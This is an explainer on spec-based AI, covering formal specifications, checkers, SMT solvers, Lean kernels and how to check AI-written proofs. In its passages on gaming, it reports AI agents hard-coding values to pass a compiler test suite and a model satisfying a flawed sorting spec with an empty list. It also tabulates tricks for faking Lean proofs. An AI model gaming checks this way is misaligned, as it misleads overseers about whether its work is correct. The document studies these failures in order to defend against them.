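# Spec-based AI: building AI systems whose outputs are guaranteed against machine-checkable specifications

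## What spec-based AI is and where the idea comes from

Spec-based AI, or specification-based AI, is an approach to building AI systems in which people state their requirements in a formal language. They accept an output only if a program that uses no machine learning can verify that it meets those requirements. The approach grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct, and it still works best for software. Some advocates hope to extend it to chemistry, power grids and other parts of the physical world.

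Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that compresses files. They would usually judge the result by reading the code and testing whether some files are unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. They could instead ask for the program together with a proof that decompression always restores the original, and give both to a small program that checks each step of the proof and accepts or rejects it.

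*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer on the team behind Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, and the new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that, for every sequence of bytes shorter than one gibibyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The theorem covers all files below that size, not just the ones used in the tests.

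The limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Lean (2026) published a later version of the theorem in June that lets the caller set the limit to any size. But the theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that left every file unchanged, so it is no evidence that the program makes files smaller or that other software can read them. The evidence for those properties still comes from the tests.

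### The basic terms

In a simple example, a host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who must not sit together. The *specification* is a statement in a formal language of which outputs are acceptable. Here, it requires that every guest has exactly one table and that no listed pair shares one. The *checker* is the non-learned program that tests whether an output meets the specification. In this case, it looks up two table numbers for each listed pair, which takes a few lines of code regardless of who or what made the plan.

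Now suppose the answer is that no such plan exists. The host has no plan to inspect, and needs a *certificate*: evidence, such as a proof, that comes with an output and that a program can check mechanically. Three guests who all refuse to sit with one another would be enough. More generally, so would any ring with an odd number of guests in which each neighbouring pair is on the list, because if the host alternates tables around the ring, the last guest ends up at the same table as the first. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the mathematical form of this puzzle, colouring a graph with two colours, to introduce algorithms that deliver a certificate with every answer. The paper points out that the user only has to understand why an odd ring rules out a plan, and doesn't need the further theorem that every impossible list contains such a ring.

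The user also doesn't have to trust or understand the program that found the ring. McConnell and colleagues were writing about conventional algorithms, but their argument doesn't depend on where the answer came from, so it applies equally to a language model. This is why people can hope for guarantees about a system's outputs even when nobody understands its inner workings.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, such as a seating plan that puts a listed pair at the same table. It is *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification. The seating checker is both. For harder specifications, people usually keep soundness and give up completeness, because rejecting a good output wastes time, while an unsound checker can let a bad one into use. For example, a checker that requires a proof will reject a correct program if its proof has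 a gap. McConnell and colleagues note that a rejection may mean only that the certificate was bad. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every output is sound.

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a property holds in every case that meets stated assumptions, such as the zlib theorem. A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on how often a property fails for inputs from a stated distribution. For example, if a seating program produces a valid plan for each of 1,000 guest lists picked at random from a large collection, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.3% of the collection. This bound doesn't apply to lists from elsewhere, or to a list designed to make the program fail.

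### System, environment, property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard form of the question that formal verification answers: does the system *S*, in the environment *E*, satisfy the property Φ? People have to describe all three mathematically. The answer is yes or no. A no normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ, and some tools provide a certificate with a yes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same question as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *M* is the system, *P* is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies". According to that paper, the environment is described to make the assumptions explicit.

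In the zlib case, *S* is the pair of functions, Φ is the equation between the original and the restored data, and the size limit is an assumption that belongs in *E*. A self-driving car is much harder to describe in these terms. Seshia and colleagues think it is easy enough to state that the car must keep a minimum distance from every other object, but they doubt that anyone could even list the variables needed to describe rush-hour traffic.

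Much therefore depends on what Φ is about. In a 1989 draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification is that the program clears an airplane to land after the previous one has reportedly landed and left the runway. This concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and internal records, so whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question about its text. A second specification is that the airplanes land safely, which becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of sensors, radio links, and pilots who follow instructions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that for some AI systems it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it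 has, which is easier because it avoids modelling the real environment. But such a proof remains valid even when that knowledge is wrong, so it does not rule out a collision on the runway.

The choice of *S* matters as much, because it determines what the guarantee covers. If *S* is a single output, the guarantee covers only that output. Claude's proof applies to every file below the size limit, but not to the next program Claude writes. If *S* is the model, a proof would have to cover everything the model can produce from any input that *E* allows, which is a far larger task. A useful middle course is to put a sound checker between the model and its users and release only the outputs it accepts. Every released output then meets the specification, even though nobody has proved anything about the model. If the model fails to produce an output that the checker accepts, users get no answer.

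Designers can obtain a guarantee at four points:

- after generation, when the model has finished and a checker examines the output along with any certificate;
- during generation, by blocking each next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a formal rule, a technique known as constrained decoding;
- in the trained network, by proving before use that it has some property for every input in a given set, which is neural network verification;
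- at the moment of action, by checking each step that a running system is about to take and stopping or replacing those that violate the specification.

### From program verification to Atlas Computing

The oldest of these ideas is to prove properties of a finished program. According to McCarthy, Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct, Turing in the late 1940s, but neither proof appeared in print until long after its author's death. McCarthy stated the general aim in his 1962 paper *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (reissued in 1996): "Instead of debugging a program, one should prove that it meets its specifications." He wanted a computer to check the proof, and he thought this was promising because a computer can do more work on each step than a human reader is willing to do.

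Progress was slow. Robert Floyd published a general proof method in 1967, but verification was still not in wide commercial use when McCarthy argued in his 1989 draft against giving up on it after almost thirty years. The main obstacle was the amount of work involved, because people had to write the proofs. A few projects managed it. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its formal specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cited it in 2016 as a sign of the field's progress.

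Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that Evan Miyazono started in October 2023, proposed to make this a general pattern for AI. Miyazono (2024) called it "specification-based AI" in *Announcing Atlas Computing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this approach, users, who may be individuals, groups or institutions, write specifications that contain at least their baseline safety requirements and examine them with non-learned tools. A separate system takes a specification and generates candidate solutions, each with evidence that it satisfies the specification. Software then reviews the evidence. Miyazono observed that with the general-purpose models of the time, people at best reviewed every candidate by hand.

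The organisation had two staff and nearly $1 million. It presented its work as a complement to Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British funding agency ARIA. The Foresight Institute, which hosted a talk by Miyazono, linked that work to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. The organisation's aims were deliberately piecemeal. Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, told supporters that AI could have quantitative safety guarantees "in scoped domains like other types of engineering", and that people could fill in the gaps between domains afterwards.

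Software was the first such domain. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code, and argues that AI could remove the extra cost. It calls for four kinds of tools. Two deal only with specifications, either drafting them from ordinary language or helping people understand, compare and improve them. The other two would write programs from specifications and supply "objective proofs (or evidence)" that the programs comply. Atlas's later funding was for work on specifications. Schmidt Sciences lists a project in which Atlas is to build an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for code. Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, reports that by February 2026 the group had adopted a broader strategy of building organisations to work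 on neglected problems in making society resilient to AI.

### Comparison with other safety methods

The 2024 announcement compared specification-based AI with three other ways of reducing risk from AI and described it as compatible with all of them. The most similar approach is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. In Miyazono's analogy, people are the legislators in Constitutional AI, but their laws are so nuanced and subjective that a language model has to serve as executive and judiciary. *Announcing Atlas Computing* calls the use of specifications a possible "variation or subset" of this, in which a non-learned system enforces an objective baseline. "Subset" overstates the similarity. In both approaches people write rules and machines apply them at scale, but the main point of the proposal is to have a non-learned system, rather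 than a language model, act as the judge.

Researchers who work on evaluations look for metrics that demonstrate that a model's outputs are safe. Atlas's architecture would state goals as conditions on a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the relevant part of the world. It would use this model to work out what a proposed policy would do. Scalable oversight is research into supervising AI systems that produce too much work, or work that is too difficult, for people to review unaided. The announcement describes specification-based AI as a form of scalable oversight in which proofs replace the part of the review that covers baseline safety requirements.

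"Objective" here means that anyone can run the same checker on the same output and certificate and get the same answer, without relying on a learned judge. A language model that grades outputs may have the same blind spots as the model it grades, and a model trained against it can learn which errors the grader misses. Fixed tests have a similar weakness. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* cites a C compiler, built by AI agents at Anthropic, in which some values were hard-coded to satisfy the test suite.

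The essay also claims that a proof "cannot be gamed". If the checker is sound, this is true of checking a program against its specification. It is too strong a claim about the whole process, because a program can meet a careless specification in a way nobody wanted. The essay concedes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means.

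### Specifications in prose

Programmers now use the word "spec" far more often in spec-driven development than for machine-checkable specifications. In this practice, which spread quickly from 2025, a developer writes a description of the intended behaviour before an AI coding agent writes the code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 such files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. The files are typically lightly formatted text. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the description no longer has to be formal or executable because an agent reads natural language directly. The developers they studied reported more reliable agents, but also more time spent on planning and review.

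Such a file is guidance that the agent interprets for itself. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three of the tools and often saw agents ignore instructions. In one case the agent mistook notes about existing parts of a program for a new specification and generated all of those parts again. When she generated code repeatedly from the same spec, the results differed. With a formal specification and a checker, that variation would matter much less, because the checker would accept or reject each version separately.

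The documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave differ from machine-checkable specifications, even when a company calls its document a spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework", using "formal" to mean official. The Model Spec is written in English, mainly for human readers. OpenAI presents it as a target and does not claim that its models already comply in full. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". OpenAI measures compliance by running its models through a suite of test scenarios, and reports the rate for each section.

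## What a machine-checkable specification says

Specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. At a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, some researchers used the word for a description of how a program should behave, and others for nearly everything people produce when developing software, including the code. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that the participants agreed to discuss the properties of specifications, such as whether they are formal or readable, instead of settling on a definition. Spec-based AI needs specifications that a program can check by testing or proof. The languages for writing them differ greatly in what they can express.

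### Kinds of specification

Data schemas and grammars are the least expressive kind of specification because they only fix the form of a text. A grammar for arithmetic accepts "(2+3)×4" and rejects "(2+3×4". A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each must hold. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the schemas developers impose on language models typically describe the output's syntax, not its meaning. One failure it lists is a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. A schema requiring every offer to include a model name and a price would have accepted this offer. A minimum price would have blocked it, but a schema can't require the price to match today's price list, because that depends on facts outside the text.

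A *type* restricts the values that a variable can hold, or that a function can take and return. In many programming languages, a compiler checks types before the program runs. A sorting function might have the type "takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers", but a function that reverses the list could have the same type. Some languages have more informative types. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the examples of a type for integers above zero, and a type for matrix multiplication that requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. A function with the matrix multiplication type could still return a matrix in which every number is wrong. Lean's types can express almost any mathematical statement, including the conditions that programmers more often write separately from the type.

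Those conditions are *preconditions* and *postconditions*, which relate a program's result to its input. They go back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In today's notation, {P} c {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the program c runs, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for such conditions. The program returns the larger of two integers, a and b. Its precondition is "true", so it has to work for all integers. Its postcondition is that the result is at least a, is at least b, and equals a or b. Without that last requirement, the program could return any number at least as large as both.

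A Hoare triple doesn't specify what happens between a program's start and finish. In Hoare's original version, a program that runs forever satisfies every triple, because the postcondition Q only has to hold if the program finishes. Dafny's rules also require a proof that the program terminates.

Many systems are not supposed to finish at all. *Temporal logic* describes behaviour over time, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the airport program in McCarthy's example, one could require that:

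- always, if the program clears an airplane to land, the runway is empty;
- always, if an airplane asks to land, the program eventually clears it.

A program that never clears anyone meets the empty-runway requirement. The other requirement rules that program out but sets no deadline, so an airplane could run out of fuel while waiting. Some variants, such as signal temporal logic, can express a deadline like "within ten minutes". These formulas are easy to get wrong. According to the summary by Chechik and colleagues, a speaker at the Dagstuhl seminar noted that linear temporal logic, a widely used variant, has a reputation for being difficult to read and write correctly.

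Neural networks need a different approach, because people usually train them for tasks where nobody can define the right answer for every input. A typical specification covers only part of the input space and requires that for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. One property its engineers wrote is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The property does not specify which of the other four pieces of advice is right.

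When inputs are images, engineers can't describe a region such as "pictures of pedestrians" in a formula. They often settle for *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to a particular input x̂ make only small changes to the output:

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here ‖·‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that the engineer chooses. A network can satisfy the formula without being accurate, for example by giving the same answer to every image. The formula also covers only inputs near x̂. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should ideally cover all the inputs a network will receive in use, but that these inputs usually have no precise definition. Engineers approximate them with small regions around each training example.

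The usual language for such properties is VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) found in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version, though it looked formal, had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning, so tools had adopted incompatible variants. Users also could not specify whether numbers were exact real numbers or the rounded ones that computers use. Two tools could therefore read the same file and check different properties. Version 2.0 defines all of this, and its designers formalised the definitions in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs.

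*Probabilistic* conditions limit how often something may happen, for example by requiring that the chance of harm is at most p. Stoica and colleagues stress that a specification can be unambiguous even if the system behaves randomly, and give a standard queue model as an example. Suppose emergency calls arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one operator handles them in order at an average rate of μ per hour, with μ greater than λ. In this model, the chance that a call takes more than t hours from arrival to completion is e^(−(μ−λ)t). If four calls arrive per hour and the operator can handle ten, the chance that a call takes more than half an hour is e^(−3), or just under 5%, so the system meets the specification "at most 5% of calls take more than half an hour". With five arrivals per hour, the chance rises to about 8% and the system no longer meets the specification.

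The calculation is exact only for the model. If nobody knows the real rates, people have to estimate the probability from observed calls, which gives a statistical guarantee at best. The condition also treats a wait of 31 minutes the same as one of five hours.

### Specifying a sorting function

*Djinnlang* (2026) calls sorting the canonical example for a specification language. A natural first attempt at specifying it is to require that no element of the output is greater than the one after it.

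*The Specification Spectrum* presents a test for a sorting function that checks, on thousands of random lists, only that no neighbouring elements in the output are in the wrong order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would pass every time, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements. More test cases wouldn't help, and neither would replacing the test with a proof, because the fault is in the condition itself.

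A language model has exploited this kind of loophole. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required the following for every number x:

x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result).

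The model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted its proof. In an empty list, no number is present and no number occurs exactly once, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, and the condition holds. The formula was presumably meant to require separately that the result contain the same numbers as the input and that each of them occur once, but it merged these into one condition.

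A specification for ordinary sorting must also require the output to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every value occurs as many times in the output as in the input. This rules out programs that return an empty list for a nonempty input, drop duplicates, or add new elements. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) uses these two conditions, that the output is in order and that it has the same elements as the input, to specify a sorting program.

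For integers, the two conditions allow only one output. The smallest element has to come first, then the smallest of those that remain, and so on. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, the only acceptable output is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 9. This depends on ≤ being a total order, which means, among other things, that two different values can't each be less than or equal to the other. *Djinnlang* requires a proof of this to establish that sorting has a single result. But if a program sorts customer records by surname, the specification allows two customers called Smith to appear in either order.

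The specification still doesn't limit running time or memory, so a program can satisfy it and be useless in practice. For example, a program could try every ordering of the list until it finds one that is in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. A program that needs more memory than any computer has could also satisfy the specification. To rule out such programs, the author would have to limit the number of steps and the amount of memory. A formula that relates only the input to the output can't express those limits, so the specification language needs some way to count steps and measure memory.

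### How specifications go wrong

A specification is *too weak* if it accepts outputs that people don't want, as "the output is in order" does. It is *too strong* if it rejects outputs that people would be happy with, for instance by requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order when nobody cares. A good sorting program that swaps two customers named Smith would then fail.

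A specification is *vacuous* if every program satisfies it, often because its requirements never apply. "If the input is empty and contains a 3, the output is in order" is a vacuous specification of sorting. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification to test how well measures of specification quality detect vacuity. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every incorrect one, so it received perfect scores. But its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so a program could satisfy the specification without handling any of those inputs correctly.

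A specification can also be vacuous for most inputs but not all. Nair and colleagues found an example in a published benchmark's reference specification for computing the area of a triangle from its base and height. It required two things if the base is zero: that the area is zero, and that if the base is not zero, twice the area divided by the base equals the height. Since both requirements apply only when the base is zero, the specification doesn't constrain the area of any real triangle. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, an area of 999 satisfies it. Lean's type checker accepted the specification because the formula is well formed.

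A *contradictory* specification is one that no program can satisfy. Suppose the sorting specification required each element to be less than the next, instead of less than or equal to it. For the input 1, 1, the output would have to contain both ones and be strictly increasing, which is impossible. A specification for a system that responds to its surroundings may be free of contradictions and still be *unrealisable*, meaning that no system can meet it under everything the surroundings might do. For example, a system that can't predict visitors can't meet a requirement to turn on a light one minute before each visitor arrives.

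If a specification is too strong or contradictory, good programs fail, and somebody will probably investigate why. Mistakes that make it too weak or vacuous are harder to notice because proofs succeed easily. Contradictory preconditions are also hard to notice, since no input can satisfy them and every program passes.

Weak specifications are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected random samples of successful solutions in their benchmark and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from other languages. Bakšys and colleagues found that specifications written by a language model were often too weak. Rounds of error correction made this worse, because the model tended to weaken the postconditions. Finding out whether a specification matches what people meant is a separate and harder problem.

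### Partial specifications

A *partial specification* deliberately covers only some of what people want, such as a program never crashing. This is useful because nobody has to define the right answer, so the same specification can apply to very different programs.

Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a tool that uses a language model to annotate programs in C, a language in which memory errors are a common source of security flaws. A separate program, CN, checks the annotations. If the check passes, the code is free of errors such as using memory it has already released, and of undefined behaviour, where C's rules allow anything to happen. This guarantee is valuable for software that attackers can reach, but it doesn't establish that a program does its job, since a sorting program that always returns an empty list can also be free of memory errors.

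Other partial specifications are much less useful. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes one for a function that separately sorts the numbers at even and odd positions in a list. It requires only that, if the function succeeds, the output is as long as the input, so a function that returned the input unchanged would satisfy it. According to the accompanying comment, the property comes from the shape of the code and not from the purpose of the function.

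Whether a formula is a reasonable partial specification or too weak depends on what people take it to establish. "The output has the right length" is fine as a claim about length, but someone who hears that the program is "verified" may wrongly assume that it sorts.

### Stating a task and judging a solution

We can describe a task clearly and still not know how to recognise a good answer. Stoica and colleagues therefore distinguish a *statement specification*, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the result. In software development, a requirements document can be the statement specification and a set of tests the solution specification. With a proof assistant, which is software for writing and mechanically checking proofs, the formal specification is the statement specification and the proof is the solution specification.

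Sometimes one sentence both states the task and gives a criterion for checking the answer. An example is "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. This obvious check is slightly weaker than the task, because it doesn't show that the list of solutions is complete. An answer of only "0" passes, and so does an empty list. Factorising the equation as x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0 confirms that 0, 1 and −1 are all the solutions.

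"What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but it doesn't give the user a way to tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is unclear, since there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas, but the user can easily fix that. Stoica and colleagues consider a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style inherently ambiguous, both as a statement of the task and as a criterion for judging the result, because users may not know what a good poem looks like until they see one.

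Spec-based AI can only guarantee properties that a program can check. A checker can confirm that a poem has 14 lines and contains the word "horse", but not that it is good. It also can't confirm that an answer is helpful, because that depends on what the person wanted it for, which is often not in the prompt. A program can check substitutes, such as whether the answer has the requested format or whether the user rated it highly, but people sometimes give high ratings to answers that mislead them.

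"Fair" has several formal criteria, and people disagree about which is right. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in one group and 20 in the other would repay. If fairness means lending to exactly those who would repay, the bank approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other. If it means approving the same share of both groups, the bank has to turn down some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A program can check either rule once the relevant facts are known, but people have to choose which rule to use.

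### Expressive power and automatic checking

No checker can take any program and any specification and always give the right answer. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

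The sorting example shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list correctly. The new program sorts if A stops, but never reaches the sorting step if A runs forever. Checking whether the new program sorts would therefore determine whether A stops on i. But no program can determine this for every A and i, because the halting problem is undecidable, so the sorting checker can't exist.

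The theorem rules out a method that decides every case automatically. People can still prove that a particular program sorts, or check a single finished list. Each kind of specification avoids the problem differently, usually with some drawback.

Schemas and grammars can be checked automatically because they deal only with a finite piece of text, but they ignore what the text means. Type checkers apply fixed rules to how a program is written, so they reject some programs that would work. Many would reject a function that should return a number if it contains a branch returning text, even if that branch can never run. A program can check a temporal logic specification automatically by examining every state of a system if the number of states is finite, but that number can be enormous. A neural network of fixed size also has only finitely many possible inputs on a real computer. A program could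 in principle try them all, but for images this would take far too long, so researchers have developed other methods for proving properties of networks.

Preconditions and postconditions can express far more about ordinary programs, but checking them can't be fully automated. Dafny uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. Bakšys and colleagues explain that when the solver can't find an answer, the programmer has to add hints, such as intermediate facts or a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the programmer may have to supply the whole proof. Finding the proof is the hard part, and people or AI systems can use any method to do it. A computer can then check the finished proof mechanically, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out.

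## How an output is checked, and what the check takes on trust

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, so people can rely on the output of a system they don't trust by checking it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and that more than 700 people have contributed to it since 2017. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one program can check the whole library in about 100 seconds.

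Suppose the host in the seating example gets a third table. On the worst guest lists, every known method for finding a valid plan takes time that grows exponentially with the number of guests. Checking a finished plan still takes only two lookups for each listed pair. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the standard formal version, which goes back to Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin and in which a prover with exponential time sends a certificate of limited length to a checker with only polynomial time.

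Not every claim has a certificate that is easy to check. With three tables, an odd ring of guests no longer proves that no plan exists, because three tables are enough to seat any ring. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is short for every list that makes a three-table plan impossible.

### How an SMT solver checks a property

To prove that a property always holds, an SMT solver looks for a case where it fails. Take the earlier example of a program that returns the larger of two integers. If a > b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b. Call the result r. A tool such as Dafny turns the program into a formula, adds the opposite of the postcondition, and asks the solver whether any integers satisfy all of this at once:

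- if a > b, then r = a;
- if a ≤ b, then r = b;
- r < a, or r < b, or r differs from both a and b.

The solver treats each comparison as a statement that is either true or false, and searches for a combination of truth values that the rules of arithmetic allow. If a > b, then r = a, so r is not less than a or b and doesn't differ from both, and the last condition fails. If a ≤ b, then r = b, and the condition fails again. No combination is left, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable). There is no counterexample, so the program is correct for all integers.

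If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">", the solver would have returned "sat" and a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0, for which the program returns 0.

The solver can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. No method can decide every formula that multiplies integer variables together, so every solver will fail to decide some of them. A sound checker has to reject the program in both cases, so it sometimes rejects a correct one.

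### How a kernel checks a proof

An "unsat" answer is hard to check by hand, and an SMT solver is a large program that may have bugs. Proof assistants reduce this problem by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. The search has to produce a proof with every step written out, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

Suppose a library contains the theorem that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Someone uses it to prove 3 ≤ 10, supplying proofs of 3 ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ 10. The kernel substitutes 3, 7 and 10 for x, y and z. It then checks that the supplied proofs establish exactly the two conditions, and that the conclusion is exactly 3 ≤ 10. If the second proof had been of 8 ≤ 10, the kernel would have rejected the argument, even though its conclusion is true. Other steps need a calculation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel replaces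 "+" with its definition and works out both sides.

This arrangement protects users from errors in the search. Lean's August 2026 release notes describe a bug that could make grind, one of Lean's automatic proof-finding tools, treat a single value as two different ones. In one case grind produced an invalid proof, and the kernel rejected it.

Kernels also reject some valid proofs. Lean's kernel, for example, stops when a check nests too deeply. The limit used to vary between computers, so the same proof could pass on one and fail on another. It is now a setting that users can raise.

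### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. It includes the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the model of the machine and the process that builds the software.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean provides three standard axioms, which mathematicians know to be consistent, but authors can add others. Lean's *Axioms* warns that false axioms "undermine the very foundations of proofs", because even one can make any statement provable. Definitions are just as important, because if someone redefines "+", a valid proof of "2 + 2 = 5" may not be about ordinary addition.

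Proofs about programs also need a model of the machine. For ordinary integers, adding a non-negative number never makes the total smaller. But a computer that stores numbers in eight bits, from −128 to 127, may calculate 100 + 100 as −56, so a proof about ordinary integers doesn't apply to it.

The software that surrounds a proved program can also fail. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, 2026) described a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs depend on while they run. Tests of a verified version of zlib exposed the error. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime set aside 23 bytes of memory and then read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The proofs about compression were still correct, but they assumed that the runtime worked.

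One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the machine code itself, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one particular program on x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. Such a proof still relies on a model of what each instruction does.

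### Checking Lean proofs written by AI

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The following month, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all these checks.

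Matching the statements is a separate problem that a kernel can't solve. Code that nobody has compiled is only text that looks like a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

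Checking which axioms a proof uses also exposes unfinished proofs. Lean authors can write the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a proof they haven't found yet. The Lean editor shows a double check mark next to a proved theorem, but according to Lean's reference manual, this mark appears even if an earlier result that the theorem depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists everything the theorem assumes, with a placeholder shown as `sorryAx`. The list also shows whether a proof relies on the result of compiled code, which makes some proofs much faster to check but adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

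Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tested these checks on seven small files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven compiled. The results for four of the tricks were:

| Trick | List of axioms | Rechecking the stored proof with Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Write `sorry` instead of a proof | Shows `sorryAx` | Accepts |
| Declare "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | Shows the new axiom | Accepts |
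| Switch off the kernel's check | Shows nothing | Rejects |
| Redefine "+" | Shows nothing | Accepts |

Only a reader who looks at the definitions will notice that "+" has been redefined. Checking with more kernels doesn't help. Karazoupis (2026) got a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture past six kernels in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

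The answers to Buzzard's questions can also change over time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the other files depended on an additional standard axiom because Lean's library had changed. A claim that Lean has checked a proof should therefore name the version of Lean.

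Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For these it recommends Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a statement the user trusts. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in the catalogue of Lean packages, it works as follows:

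1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds this file and the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports both to a simple format.
3. It checks that the solution proves the same statement, and that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
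5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel.

This greatly reduces how much people have to read. For a proof about distances between points, readers need to audit only the file with the statement, according to Reservoir, because they don't have to trust any of the proof code. They still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator and at least one kernel.

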